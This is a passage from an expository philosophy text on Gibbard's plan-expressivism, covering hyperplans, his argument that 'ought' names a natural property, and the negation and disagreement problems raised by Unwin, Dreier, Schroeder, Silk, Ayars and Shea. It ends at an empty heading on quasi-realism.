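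The people in the model are idealised too. If Holmes's plans are inconsistent, the set of hyperplans compatible with them is empty. The same is true of someone whose plans are inconsistent in a different way, so the model represents the two of them as being in the same state. The model also has no degrees of confidence, unless one adds them. Holmes either rules out a pair or leaves it open, and he can't be three-quarters sure that packing is the thing to do. Yalcin sets degrees of confidence aside for simplicity, which does little harm when the question is which inferences are valid.

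One can also use the pairs without being an expressivist. MacFarlane applies them to vague words such as "large", where a hyperplan includes a plan for how big an apple must be before one calls it large. He says that his case does not depend on Gibbard's being right about "ought". Yalcin holds that one generally cannot infer expressivism from a semantic theory, because expressivism is a view about what people are doing when they use the sentences. A realist could accept all 18 pairs and every count in the table, and add that one of the nine hyperplans is correct, much as one of the two worlds is actual.

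Suppose a reader knows every fact about Holmes and Moriarty, including that Moriarty is coming. One world remains, paired with each of nine hyperplans. In three of these pairs packing is the thing to do, in three staying is, and in three Holmes may do either. The facts have ruled out half of the eighteen pairs without favouring any answer. But this result follows from how Gibbard built the model, by pairing every world with every hyperplan. The model states the expressivist's view of Holmes's case precisely, and someone who believes that the facts settle what Holmes ought to do will say that most of those pairs should never have been included.

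## Gibbard's claim that "ought" picks out a natural property, 2003 to 2006

Gibbard thought that plans and facts are tied more closely than this free pairing suggests. In *Thinking How to Live* he argued that everyone who makes plans must accept supervenience, the principle that what somebody ought to do cannot differ between two situations unless the facts differ too. He then argued that every planner must also accept that some factual property constitutes being okay to do, which sounds like the naturalism Ayer rejected. "Okay" is Gibbard's word for an option that a plan permits.

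### Why like cases need like plans

*Is Gibbard a Realist?* (Schroeter and Schroeter 2005) sets out the argument for supervenience. A planner has to be able to apply her plan, so she must pick out situations and actions by ordinary factual features, and ultimately by features she can observe. Holmes can plan to pack if he sees Moriarty's carriage in the street, but a plan to pack whenever packing is the thing to do would give him nothing to look for. Suppose that two evenings are alike in every factual respect, and that somebody advises Holmes to pack on one and stay on the other. Holmes could not follow the advice, because he could never find out which evening it was.

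The formal model gives the same result. A hyperplan is a function, so it cannot return two different answers for one situation. Gibbard calls one imaginary hyperplanner Hera, and her plans will respect supervenience whatever they are.

Hardly anyone disputes that the moral supervenes on the descriptive. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, knows of nobody, naturalist or not, who denies it. Gibbard contributes a reason for it. One may well wonder why, if "ought" names a further feature of acts, that feature never varies without a descriptive difference. But if "ought" expresses plans, a person who let what ought to be done vary in this way would have a plan that nobody could follow.

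The argument yields a stronger principle than the usual one. Suppose an odourless gas is leaking into Holmes's sitting room and he has no way of noticing it. Many people would say he ought to get out anyway. The usual principle allows this, because the gas is a factual difference between his room and a safe one, but no plan Holmes can apply will treat the two rooms differently. The argument from plans therefore best fits what Gibbard calls "subjective oughts" in his 2009 lecture, meaning what a person ought to do in light of his own evidence, leaving aside truths he has no way of knowing.

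### From plans to a property

Hera's hyperplan sorts every possible act into those she permits and those she forbids. As Majors reconstructs the argument, Gibbard describes in factual terms the kind of act Hera settles on in each situation, then joins all the descriptions with "or". An act fits the resulting description exactly when Hera's plans favour it, and since every part of the description is factual, so is the whole.

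A real list of this kind would be infinite, but in the packing example Holmes has only four possible acts, two in each world. For someone who accepts hyperplan h2, the okay acts are packing while Moriarty is coming and staying while he is not. That description does not contain the word "ought", and a person with no plans could check whether an act fits it.

Nobody is as decided as Hera, so Gibbard needs a way to get from her to the rest of us. He uses what he calls the principle of commitment. In Morton's statement of it, a person is committed to a claim if he would accept it in every hyperstate that he could reach without changing his mind. He may fill gaps, that is, but may not come to accept anything he now denies. Applied to Watson, the argument goes like this:

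1. Watson has decided only that Holmes is to pack, and do nothing else, if Moriarty comes. He could go on to accept h1, h2 or h3 without changing his mind.
2. If he settled on h1, the okay acts would be packing while Moriarty is coming and packing while he is not. On h2 they would be packing in the one case and staying in the other. On h3 every act would be okay except staying while Moriarty is coming.
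3. So whichever hyperplan he settled on, he would accept that some factual description fits all the okay acts and no others.
4. By the principle of commitment, Watson is already committed to that claim, although he has not settled which description it is.

The argument doesn't depend on what Watson has decided. If he had decided nothing about Holmes, he would have nine hyperplans to choose from instead of three, and step 3 would still hold.

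### The order of the quantifiers

Gibbard's result is easy to overstate. Given a hyperplan, "packing is the thing to do" is true in a definite set of worlds, but the set depends on the hyperplan. The nine hyperplans in the packing example yield four different sets.

| Worlds in which packing is the thing to do | Hyperplans |
|---|---|
| both worlds | h1 |
| only the world where Moriarty is coming | h2, h3 |
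| only the world where he is not coming | h4, h7 |
| neither world | h5, h6, h8, h9 |

The range of candidates is even wider for acts. Each of the nine hyperplans permits a different set of Holmes's four possible acts, so there are nine candidates for the property of being okay to do.

Gibbard's argument shows that for every hyperplan there is some factual property that all and only the okay acts have (∀h∃P). It does not show that one factual property belongs to all and only the okay acts under every hyperplan (∃P∀h), and even in this small example none does. The sentence "Some factual property constitutes being okay to do" holds at all 18 fact-plan worlds, so accepting it rules nothing out. The sentence "Being okay to do is being a case of packing while Moriarty is coming or of staying while he is not" holds at only two, the pairs that contain h2, so accepting it means adopting a complete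 plan for Holmes.

Some everyday cases have the same structure. Watson may be sure that Moriarty is hiding in one of a train's nine carriages without being sure which one. But Moriarty is in a particular carriage, whatever Watson knows. Realists believe that something similar is true of "ought", but Gibbard's argument does not require this.

Majors compares Gibbard's argument with one by Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher who is a naturalist about ethics. As Majors reports it, Jackson starts from an ethical sentence E and considers all the worlds in which E is true. Each has a complete descriptive nature, which one could in principle write down in a very long descriptive sentence. Joining all these sentences with "or" gives a sentence D. By supervenience, E and D are true in exactly the same worlds, and Jackson concludes that ethical properties are descriptive properties. Majors treats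 the two arguments as making essentially the same claims, that a complex disjunctive property corresponds to each normative concept and that this property is natural. But Jackson assumes that there is a single set of worlds in which E is true, while on Gibbard's model a normative sentence has such a set only relative to a hyperplan. For the packing example, one would therefore have to run Jackson's argument nine times, once for each hyperplan, and for "packing is the thing to do" the nine runs would yield four different sentences D. For the same reason, an ideal reasoner who knew that some factual property constitutes being okay could not yet derive whether Holmes ought to pack.

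Majors objects to both versions. He accepts that the long description may exist, even if it is infinitely long, but argues that this route to naturalism violates constraints on natural kinds, which are classes such as gold or water. A description that joins everything Hera permits with "or" need not pick out such a class. Gibbard has a reply, because his notion of a property is undemanding and requires only that a factual description determine which things have the property. The reply is adequate, but on this notion, the claim that some natural property constitutes being okay adds very little to supervenience.

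### One property and two concepts

G. E. Moore argued early in the twentieth century that goodness is not a natural property, because one can always doubt, without confusion, whether a thing with some natural property is good. Gibbard accepts that such doubt is always possible but does not conclude that goodness is non-natural. On the test he shares with Moore, two concepts are distinct if a rational person can accept a sentence containing one and reject the same sentence with the other substituted. The concepts of water and H2O are distinct by this test, since people knew a great deal about water before anyone had heard of hydrogen, but water and H2O are the same substance. In the same way, Gibbard says, Moore's arguments show that the *concept* of good cannot be defined in naturalistic terms, but the *property* may still be a natural one.

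Hera, one of Gibbard's imaginary planners, plans for every situation anyone could be in to do whatever gives that person the most pleasure. Zeus, another of them, plans always to do what brings the most glory. Hera therefore thinks that being the thing to do consists in maximising one's pleasure. She can still accept that Zeus understands the words "the thing to do", just as a chemist can accept that a child who has never heard of H2O knows what "water" means.

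The comparison with water is limited, because chemists discovered what water consists in by experiment, while on Gibbard's view, which natural property being good consists in is a substantive ethical question, and to answer it is to take a position on how to live. This is how he can call the property natural and still leave ethics outside science. In his 2006 Berkeley lectures, Gibbard imagines deciding to help a man in need, thinking that it would be wrong not to. A full biological account of him would include his coming to that conclusion, but no fact that he had got it right. The account would also include every natural property of the act, among them whichever one constitutes its being the thing to do, but it would not identify which one that was.

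### Morton's objection to the principle of commitment

Supervenience holds for Hera because of what plans are, but for Watson only because of the principle of commitment, which Morton thinks is either false or too weak for what Gibbard does with it.

Morton has no opinion about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and he *believes* that he has no opinion. Suppose he fills every gap in his opinions without giving up any existing belief. He will end up believing, say, that the next prime minister will be a woman, and also that he has no opinion about it. No sane person could be in that state. Considering only the hyperstates that a real, self-aware thinker could be in doesn't solve the problem, because every such thinker would believe that her opinions were complete. By the principle of commitment, Morton would then be committed now to believing that *his* opinions are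 complete, which they obviously are not.

One could let the thinker keep track of time, so that she believes "I used to have no view on this, and now I have one". Morton replies that some of these more sophisticated hyperstates would include false beliefs about their own general character. He compares them to a system of arithmetic in which one can prove of each number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it has some feature, but which also contains the sentence "Some number lacks this feature". Such a system is consistent, in that no proof in it leads to a contradiction, but its sentences cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. Likewise, someone might have a verdict on each possible act, so that from outside we can see which factual description the okay acts fit, and yet believe that some okay act fits no such description. She would then reject the claim that Gibbard says she must accept in every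 hyperstate.

Gibbard's best reply is to stop treating hyperstates as states that Watson himself might get into, since the model needs only the fact-plan worlds. We can say that Watson is committed to whatever holds at every fact-plan world he has left open, and Morton's examples then cause much less trouble. Watson has incomplete opinions in every world he leaves open, so "Watson's opinions are complete" holds at none of them. And if every okay act at a fact-plan world fits a description, then "Every okay act fits it" also holds there, because its truth there depends on the acts themselves and not on anybody's beliefs about them.

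This repair creates a problem for how Gibbard explains what the pairs have to do with Watson's state of mind, which is by describing a fully decided person who would or would not disagree with him. If no such person is possible, that explanation is at best a useful fiction. Hera can help when the question is about Watson, since she can be decided about everything and know that he isn't. She helps less with Watson's thought "*I* have not made up my mind", because nobody who had settled every question could share it.

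Morton ends with a more practical worry, that people make many of their plans because they are limited and would plan differently if they were not. Watson writes down train times because he forgets them, and wouldn't bother if he had a perfect memory. But a hyperplan covers the situation of being a forgetful man with a train to catch, and Hera can sensibly decide, however good her own memory is, that the thing to do in that situation is to write the time down.

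### Whether everyone picks out the same property

Gibbard had claimed that his result amounts to realism. Schroeter and Schroeter deny this, though they do not dispute supervenience or his logic for plans. Realists, as they define them, hold two theses. Univocity is the thesis that all competent speakers pick out the same property with "the thing to do", however differently they apply the phrase. Objectivity is the thesis that there is a standard of correctness that any speaker's current judgments may fail to meet.

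They ask us to imagine Andy, who plans to maximise hand-clasping in every possible circumstance, and Greta, who plans to maximise grass-counting. Each uses "is zing" to express plans, which on Gibbard's account is all it takes to mean "is the thing to do". Suppose the true theory of what to do is that we should promote human flourishing. Then Andy's word would pick out the promotion of human flourishing, although nothing in how he applies the word, or would be willing to revise his use of it, suggests that meaning. A charitable interpreter would say that he is talking about hand-clasping. They compare a speaker who applies the invented word "retaw" to whatever he intends to drink. Even if he mostly drinks water, "retaw" is not a word for H2O, and he would make no mistake in applying it to a glass of vodka he was about to drink.

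In the packing example, this kind of interpretation awkwardly implies that Watson and Holmes don't disagree. Suppose Watson accepts h1, on which Holmes packs in either case, and Holmes accepts h5, on which Holmes stays in either case. If each man's phrase "the thing to do" picks out whatever he plans, Watson speaks truly when he says that packing is the thing to do, and Holmes speaks truly when he answers that it isn't. Moore had complained that earlier theories left no disagreement in such cases, and Gibbard designed his account to avoid that complaint. He therefore has good reason to reject the interpretation, and with it the further charge that Hera's present judgments about what to do could never be false.

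Rejecting the interpretation does not by itself supply a better one. Gibbard can speak as a planner and say that everyone's "ought" picks out one property, and say which property he thinks it is. Watson can do the same, and can say that Holmes's words pick out packing too, which is why Holmes is wrong. Schroeter and Schroeter foresee this move and reply that realists want a neutral explanation, one that does not depend on anyone's plans. They are also unpersuaded by what Gibbard calls epistemic symmetry. If two people treat a clash of plans as a real disagreement, and not as a mere difference like taste in ice cream, each must be able to explain why the other judges badly without simply saying "because you are not me". Hera can say that love of glory blinds Zeus, and Zeus can say that Hera reasons badly. Schroeter and Schroeter correctly point out that such explanations are easy to come by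 and do not show that Hera's "ought" and Zeus's pick out the same property.

Gibbard's best reply is to admit that he has no neutral explanation and deny that there could be one. For someone who takes no position on how to live, all nine hyperplans have equal standing, and asking which of them fixes the meaning of everybody's "ought" is already asking what to do. He would have to give up the claim that expressivists can make peace with realists, at least with those who insist on Univocity in this sense. He would keep his case against Moore, since no planner has to believe in non-natural properties. Realists have no guarantee of success either. Schroeter and Schroeter allow that if the reference of "ought" depends on where careful reflection would lead each speaker, different speakers may be talking about different properties.

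### Whether the plan or the belief comes first

Philip Pettit's review of the book, *On Thinking How to Live* (2006), takes a cognitivist view. Cognitivists hold that normative judgments are beliefs, and Gibbard's result about properties seems to leave room for this view. Once someone has settled on h2, "packing is the thing to do" is true for her in exactly the worlds where Moriarty is coming, so she can check it by looking out of the window. If Hera bases every choice on the same factual property, a cognitivist can say that her judgment that an act is okay is simply her belief that the act has that property.

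That identification fails because Zeus can share Hera's belief without sharing her judgment. He may agree with her about exactly which acts would give the most pleasure and still think most of them contemptible. Watson is undecided between h1, h2 and h3, so he has no single property to judge by, yet he already judges that Holmes ought to pack if Moriarty is coming.

A more careful cognitivist will say that the judgment is a belief that the act is okay, with its own content, and that we should explain plans by such beliefs and not the other way round. In the Berkeley lectures, Gibbard considers an argument for this order of explanation that starts from ties. Suppose Holmes thinks it would be okay to pack and equally okay to stay, and he picks staying. His belief that packing was okay cannot be a plan to pack, because he has no such plan. "Ought" is easy to define in terms of "okay", since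 a person ought to do something if it is okay to do it and not okay not to. So it seems we must begin with the property of being okay, and our ability to recognise it in some acts, and only then explain "ought" and planning.

Gibbard answers by dividing a decision into two stages. Holmes first forms preferences, or "valences", among his options. If two or more options tie for best, he then simply picks one, to avoid the fate of Buridan's ass, which starved between two identical bales of hay. Normative judgment belongs to the first stage. To believe that packing is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it, and Holmes can do that and still pick staying. This account explains what it is to believe that an act is okay, rather than defining "okay", and it uses only preferences and restrictions on preferences, which Gibbard thinks we already understand. Those who start from the belief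 instead must say what "okay" means, and he doubts that they can do so without bringing in strange non-natural properties.

A cognitivist may reply that every theory leaves some word undefined, and that "okay" is as good a choice as any. But any account of human beings has to include preferences and decisions, whereas only the cognitivist needs a property that explains our planning, so the comparison favours Gibbard. His answer does rely on the difference between ruling out a preference and merely not having one, which is how the two passengers at the ticket windows differ.

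## The dispute over negation and inconsistency, from 2001

The difference between ruling something out and merely having no plan about it matters as soon as the word "not" enters a normative sentence. Nicholas Unwin raised this difficulty against Gibbard's logic in 2001. It shows up in three reports about Holmes:

- Holmes does not think he ought to pack.
- Holmes thinks it is not the case that he ought to pack.
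- Holmes thinks he ought not to pack.

If Holmes has never considered packing, only the first report is true. The second is true only if he has a view, though that view may just be that he can do as he likes. The third is true only if he has ruled out packing.

If thinking one ought to pack is simply planning to pack, then "Holmes thinks he ought to pack" means "Holmes plans to pack". But the first sentence can be negated in three places and the second in only two. "Holmes does not plan to pack" translates "Holmes does not think he ought to pack", and "Holmes plans not to pack" translates "Holmes thinks he ought not to pack". Neither translates "Holmes thinks it is not the case that he ought to pack".

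Silk (2015), in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, considers what attitude the negation of "Alice has to help the poor" could express. He takes the original sentence to express an attitude of requiring her to help. "Alice doesn't have to help the poor" cannot express a requirement that she not help, because "Alice has to not help the poor" already expresses that. Nor can it express the mere absence of a requirement, since people with no opinion about Alice lack the requirement too. The natural answer is that it expresses permission for her not to help. But then the expressivist has two attitudes, requiring and permitting, and must explain why nobody can coherently require Alice to help while permitting her not to.

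Gibbard's model distinguishes the three reports about Holmes. If we hold fixed that Moriarty is coming, there are three hyperplans. One permits only packing, one permits only staying, and one permits either. Holmes's state of mind is the set of hyperplans he leaves open, and there are seven possible nonempty sets.

| Hyperplans Holmes leaves open | Does not think he ought to pack | Thinks it is not the case that he ought to pack | Thinks he ought not to pack |
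|---|---|---|---|
| only packing | no | no | no |
| only staying | yes | yes | yes |
| either | yes | yes | no |
| only packing; only staying | yes | no | no |
| only packing; either | yes | no | no |
| only staying; either | yes | yes | no |
| all three | yes | no | no |

The first row is the only one in which Holmes thinks he ought to pack. In three rows he thinks it is not the case that he ought to pack, and none of those rows includes the hyperplan that permits only packing. The judgment and its denial therefore share no hyperplan, so they are inconsistent in the model.

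### The objection from Dreier and Schroeder

Two sets with no members in common do not always represent conflicting states of mind. Holmes can imagine that Moriarty is dead, and then imagine that he is alive, without making any mistake. Pérez Carballo (2019), in *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality*, gives an example closer to belief, in which someone thinks something somewhat likely and also thinks its opposite somewhat likely. So disjoint sets show an inconsistency only if it is inconsistent to hold the attitude in question toward incompatible contents. Belief seems to meet this condition, but an expressivist has to show that planning does too.

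Gibbard accepts that the sets of fact-plan worlds are not enough. *Prospects for an Expressivist Theory of Meaning* (Charlow 2015) quotes him as writing that mental operations such as combining and ruling out "mimic standard logical operations on statements". If states of mind explain what sentences mean, the conflict between states of mind has to explain why the sets are disjoint, not the other way round.

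James Dreier's 2006 version of the objection concerns the rows marked "either" and "all three". In the first, Holmes is indifferent between packing and staying, and in the second he is undecided. We would naturally say that the indifferent man believes the two options are equally good, while the undecided man has no belief about which is better. An expressivist has to say more, because the belief that options are equally good is the sort of state the theory is supposed to explain.

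In his 2008 version of the problem, Mark Schroeder distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. In A-type inconsistency, someone takes the same attitude towards inconsistent contents, as when they believe both that Moriarty is coming and that he isn't. In B-type inconsistency, they take conflicting attitudes towards the same content, as when they both disapprove of murder and tolerate it. Schroeder allows expressivists to assume A-type inconsistency, since everyone has to assume it for belief. But he says that if they also assume that disapproval conflicts with tolerance, they assume everything they had to explain.

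Schroeder also worked out how an expressivist could meet this demand. As Pérez Carballo describes the proposal, someone who thinks murder wrong is *for* disapproving of murder, and someone who thinks it not wrong is *for* not disapproving of it. The extra verb provides a place for the missing "not", and the conflict is now between two cases of the same attitude, being for. Schroeder himself later raised difficulties for the resulting theory, and Pérez Carballo thinks the drawbacks of the extra structure are too great.

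### Gibbard's appeal to disagreement

Gibbard starts from the idea that a person can disagree with a state of mind, whether someone else's or his own earlier one. On Silk's reading, this disagreement corresponds to "not" in Gibbard's theory. To think it is not the case that Holmes ought to pack is to disagree with requiring him to pack. Nobody can coherently be in a state of mind and disagree with it, so Gibbard does not need to assume separately that the judgment and its denial conflict.

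Silk objects that one can disagree with requiring something without permitting the alternative. Watson might decide, after long thought, that the right response to Holmes's predicament is to take no stance on it. He would then disagree with anyone who required Holmes to pack and with anyone who permitted him to stay. Gibbard could reply that he means a kind of disagreement that excludes such neutrality. Silk worries that this would no longer be the familiar notion of disagreement, and that Gibbard would be assuming an attitude with exactly the properties he needs.

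Dreier raised a related worry in 2009, in a passage that Pérez Carballo quotes. When one person accepts a sentence and another rejects it, perhaps we can tell that they disagree only because we already take the sentence to express a real proposition. If so, the notion of disagreement that Gibbard treats as basic would depend on the descriptive account he rejects.

By 2012 Gibbard was openly stating, in a passage quoted by Yalcin, that expressivists must either explain the inconsistency of states of mind, without relying on a prior notion of consistent contents, or "help themselves to the notion unexplained". Taking disagreement as basic is the second option. It has real advantages, since one assumption replaces a long list of separate ones about requiring, permitting and forbidding. But it does not explain why being in a state of mind conflicts with disagreeing with it, and the table of hyperplans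 only represents that conflict.

Charlow thinks the negation problem and the Frege–Geach problem are both versions of a more general one. Standard semantics uses the word "not" to explain what "not" means. For example, "Packing is not the thing to do" holds at a fact-plan world exactly when "Packing is the thing to do" does not hold there. He argues that this method isn't obviously available to expressivists, who have to explain sentences in terms of states of mind. He advises them to stop assigning contents to sentences and instead treat meanings as instructions for updating a representation of somebody's state of mind. This would require a nonstandard account of "not", but he doesn't regard that as a drawback.

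### What gives a mind plan-laden content

Yalcin thinks expressivists can keep contents and use them to explain inconsistency. He builds hyperplans out of possible worlds, but he still has to answer his foundational question of what makes one set of world-hyperplan pairs the right description of Holmes's state of mind.

He starts from Lewis's view that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour, and that by nature they tend to produce behaviour that would satisfy the person's desires if his beliefs were true. Roughly, Holmes's beliefs and desires have whatever contents best fit his dispositions to act, given that he is rational in this way. Lewis adds that some contents are more eligible than others because they follow real divisions in the world. Without this condition, many absurd interpretations would fit Holmes's behaviour equally well.

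Yalcin adds planning to Lewis's account. People tend to act in ways that would carry out their plans if their factual beliefs were true. If their plans leave several options open, they tend to take the one they prefer. In a situation they have no plan for, they act on their beliefs and desires alone. So if Holmes has ruled out everything except packing, he will tend to pack when he believes Moriarty is coming, even though he would prefer to sit by the fire.

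On this view, plan-laden states of mind are inconsistent because their contents are, as with ordinary beliefs. Gibbard's 2012 condition seems to imply that such a theory isn't truly expressivist. Yalcin replies that it keeps the traditional expressivist idea that normative thought is not purely factual. This reply seems fair, and whether the theory works matters more than whether it counts as expressivist.

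As sketched, though, Yalcin's account does not distinguish an indifferent Holmes from an undecided one. The indifferent Holmes has a plan that leaves both options open, while the undecided Holmes has no plan and acts on his beliefs and desires. Both therefore do what they prefer. If both like a warm fire, both stay. Yalcin admits that the account needs more detail. It could describe how each man would react if Watson urged him to rule out staying, since only the indifferent man would have to change his mind. Without such details, Yalcin has shown how a mind could have plan-laden content in general, but not what makes the second of Unwin's reports true.

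### Silk's appeal to coherent preference

Dreier had already tried to use preference to distinguish indifference from indecision. He proposed that someone is indifferent between two options if she prefers neither to the other and ranks both the same way against every other option. An undecided person fails the second condition. For example, she may be undecided between a doughnut and ten jellybeans, and also between the doughnut and eleven jellybeans, even though she prefers eleven jellybeans to ten.

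Silk gives a counterexample to Dreier's definition of indifference. Chip prefers winning the lottery to eating either vanilla or chocolate ice cream, and prefers either flavour to being stabbed, but he has never compared the two flavours. He ranks them the same way against everything else, so the definition counts him as indifferent between them when he is undecided. Dreier recognised the problem and replied that his definition assumes people have a rich enough set of preferences.

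Silk's own theory takes weak preference, or liking one thing at least as much as another, as the basic attitude. Linguists often analyse "have to" and "may" by ranking possible worlds and looking at the best ones, and Silk interprets this ranking as the speaker's preferences. On his theory, "Holmes ought to pack" expresses a state in which Holmes packs in all the worlds the speaker ranks highest. "It is not the case that Holmes ought to pack" expresses a state in which Holmes doesn't pack in at least some of them. No single ranking has both features. Silk defines both requiring and permitting in terms of preference, so he doesn't have to treat them as two basic attitudes and assume that they conflict.

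An undecided person has a set of rankings of possible worlds, one for each way he could coherently complete his preferences. If at least one of Holmes's rankings puts a world where he doesn't pack among the best, he doesn't think he ought to pack. If every ranking does, he thinks it is not the case that he ought to pack. If every ranking has only such worlds at the top, he thinks he ought not to pack.

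Silk also describes how these states differ in practice. An indifferent person treats two options alike in every choice that involves them, while an undecided person puts off choosing. Someone who has considered two options and judged them incomparable does neither. For example, Alice is buying beer and ranks three beers, from best to worst, x, y, z by taste and y, z, x by smell. If only x and z are left, she might pick either. But she isn't indifferent between them, because when y is also available she might buy x but would never buy z, which is worse than y in both respects.

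Silk holds that such choices are evidence of a person's attitudes but do not constitute them. He needs this qualification because Holmes, with Moriarty on the stairs, has to choose even if he is undecided.

Silk's reply comes closest to explaining why a normative judgment and its denial are inconsistent. It derives the conflict from the structure of a single practical attitude, preference, and there are independent reasons to think that preferences ought to cohere. He leaves it to decision theory to explain why incoherent preferences are a fault, because he thinks the problem is more tractable there.

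Silk's definitions seem to make inconsistent judgments impossible, when they should only make them irrational. If Holmes packs in all of Watson's top-ranked worlds, it is false that he stays in some of them, yet people do sometimes hold a normative view and its denial. Silk could say that such people have preferences that fit no single ranking, perhaps because they rank things differently from one choice to the next. He would then need to explain how such disordered preferences can amount to both judgments.

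### Whether beliefs are any easier to explain

Pérez Carballo questions whether descriptivists, who think moral judgments represent how things are, can explain why accepting a sentence and its negation is inconsistent in a way that expressivists cannot. Descriptivists say that accepting a moral sentence is believing its content, that a sentence and its negation have incompatible contents, and that believing incompatible contents is inconsistent. Pérez Carballo gives a parallel argument for Gibbard's 1990 theory, which says that accepting a moral sentence is accepting a set of norms, that the sets for a sentence and its negation have no norm in common, and that accepting two such sets is inconsistent. This argument uses only one attitude, acceptance, so it meets Schroeder's demand for A-type inconsistency.

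Critics will say that the last premise assumes what the expressivist has to explain. Pérez Carballo answers that the descriptivist's last premise needs explaining too, as we can see from the example of thinking opposite things somewhat likely. He also doubts that A-type inconsistency is the only acceptable kind. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X seems inconsistent, although the contents of her preferences are not incompatible.

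Pérez Carballo mainly argues that, on most plausible theories of how thoughts come to represent things, the truth conditions of beliefs do not explain the basic inferential relations among those beliefs. Lewis's theory, as Yalcin reports it, suggests how this could be so. If we assign contents to Holmes's beliefs partly by assuming that he is rational, those contents can't in turn explain why contradictory beliefs are irrational. Pérez Carballo assumes that representation can be explained in non-representational terms, so a descriptivist who denies this can resist his argument.

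The argument doesn't provide the explanation that Dreier and Schroeder asked for, but if it succeeds, it shows that expressivism isn't the only view that lacks one. Gibbard's decision to take disagreement as basic then looks much more reasonable, because his opponents have to take the inconsistency of contradictory beliefs as basic too.

### Deciding for Mary

Ayars argues that even if Gibbard can account for disagreement within one person's mind, he still has a problem with disagreement between two people. Suppose one friend says that Mary should leave her marriage and another denies it. On Gibbard's account, the first plans to leave if *she* is in Mary's place, and the second has a plan that permits *him* to stay if *he* is in Mary's place. These plans would conflict if one person had both, but each is about what the person who has it is to do. Ayars compares them to "I'm happy", said by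 one person, and "I'm not", said by another.

Gibbard can answer that both friends are considering the same question, what to do if one is Mary, and disagree because they answer it differently. But this again assumes that a difference in plans is a disagreement.

Ayars has two further objections. First, the judgment that Mary should leave seems to be about Mary alone, just as the belief that Zoe is nervous is about Zoe, whereas a plan for being Mary is partly about the planner. Second, Gibbard seems to assign the same plan to different judgments. An egomaniac might think that everybody should always do what is best for *him*. He then accepts that if he is Mary he should do what is best for Mary, but he denies that Mary should do what is best for herself. Ayars admits that this case is not decisive.

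Ayars treats the judgment that Mary should leave as a decision that Mary leave, so a friend who disagrees has made an incompatible decision about Mary. Disagreement between two people then has the same form as conflict within one person's mind. As Ayars acknowledges, this explains disagreement between people only if an expressivist can already explain the conflict within one mind.

Ayars argues that people can decide for someone else, and do so whenever a diner asks a friend what to order and the friend says "You should get the burrito". The friend has settled the question and, if all goes well, the diner then intends to order the burrito. A decision for another person is meant to guide that person's intentions, not the decider's. This explains how someone can judge that Mary should leave without feeling any urge to help her, which would be harder to explain if the judgment were a preference.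 Ayars compares a decision that nobody asks for or acts on to a true belief that never guides action. It doesn't do what such states are for, but it isn't defective.

It must be possible to carry out a person's decisions together. If only one burrito is left, the friend can't coherently decide both that the diner is to have it and that she will have it herself. Ayars infers that it must always be possible for two people both to do what they should, and that the usual form of rational egoism, on which everyone should do what is best for himself, is therefore incoherent. When two egoists want the same object, this form of egoism implies that each of them should take it.

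But a burglar can think that the householder should call the police and that he should cut the telephone line. Ayars replies that the burglar should say only that each of them should *try*, since both can try even if they can't both succeed. She would presumably say the same about two hunted men who reach the last seat on a train together.

### Lonely Aunt and Sick Uncle

Shea's *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack* describes a case, Lonely Aunt, in which this reply is less convincing. Bob has promised to visit his great-aunt, whose nursing home allows her one visitor each weekend. His sister Ann knows that he has booked a luxury getaway and won't visit. Bob should visit, but he won't, so Ann should. The two visits cannot both take place, but the judgments are coherent, and the second depends on expecting Bob not to do what he should. Switching to "try" doesn't seem to help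 here, because Bob should actually visit, and doing so is well within his power.

Ayars could say merely that Ann should visit if Bob doesn't, which is compatible with Bob's visiting. Shea replies that once we learn that Bob won't visit, we conclude unconditionally that Ann should, and we still think that Bob should. This is an ordinary modus ponens inference, a kind that expressivists have worked hard to account for. Gibbard can accept both judgments, as he can with the two men on the train. Ayars solves the problem of disagreement by treating judgments about different people as decisions that have to fit together in one world, which is also why she has trouble accepting both judgments about Ann and Bob.

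Ann and Bob raise a different problem for Gibbard's account. Although each should visit, it is false that they should *both* visit, as a pair. Shea asks what plan the judgment about the pair could express, since no one can be in the situation of being Ann and Bob at once. Treating them as a collective agent doesn't always help. If John and Jim should both pass an exam, that doesn't mean they should divide the questions between them. Shea suggests that Ayars's account may handle such cases better, because deciding for a group can differ from deciding for each member separately.

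Shea's other main case, Sick Uncle, affects both theories. Claire can either drive to the hospital and visit her uncle or stay at home and call him. Visiting would be better, but whenever she drives to the hospital, she gives in to temptation and gets a massage at the spa next door instead. So it seems that Claire should drive there and visit, but also that she should stay at home and call, because she wouldn't visit if she drove there.

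Philosophers disagree about whether both judgments are true. Possibilists hold that a person should do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to her, so Claire should visit and it is false that she should stay at home and call. Actualists compare what would happen if a person did something with what would happen if she didn't. If Claire did not stay at home and call, she would end up at the spa and her uncle would hear from nobody, so actualists say she should stay at home and call. They also say she should drive to her uncle and visit him, since that would be better than not doing so.

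On Gibbard's model, no hyperplan can require both actions in one situation, so the actualist's two judgments have no fact-plan world in common. This makes them as inconsistent as thinking both that Holmes ought to pack and that he ought to stay. Serious people defend actualism in ethics, and even if it is false, an account of what "should" means ought not to make it self-contradictory. Shea cites Mark van Roojen's 1996 complaint that the resources expressivists use to explain inconsistency also "generate inconsistency where there seems to be none."

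A defender of Gibbard could say that only one of the judgments tells Claire what to do. Shea reports that Benjamin Kiesewetter argues for such a view by claiming that rationality can't commit a person to intentions she can't carry out together. Stephen White replies that it can if the person is already irrational, as Claire is, and Shea finds this persuasive.

Gibbard could instead make plans relative to a set of options. "Claire should visit" would express a plan for choosing among everything she can do, and "Claire should stay at home and call" would express a plan for choosing among her options other than visiting. This makes the two judgments compatible and fits how people advise someone who they know won't take the best course. But Shea points out that expressivists would then have to choose between actualism and possibilism to say what a plan is.

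## Quasi-realism on truth, error and objectivity, from 1984 to the present

Besides drawing inferences from normative judgments, people call them true or false, say that somebody was mistaken, and insist that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it. An expressivist who can explain why normative judgments conflict must still account for this talk. Ayer had no room for moral truth, but Simon Blackburn argued in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that an expressivist may talk in these ways. He called the project of showing this "quasi-realism". In a review of the book, Wright (1985) described the expressivist as taking over every linguistic device characteristic of factual talk. To earn the right to do so, the expressivist must start from attitudes alone and explain why people who have them would come to speak as if there were moral facts.

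### "True" as a word that adds nothing

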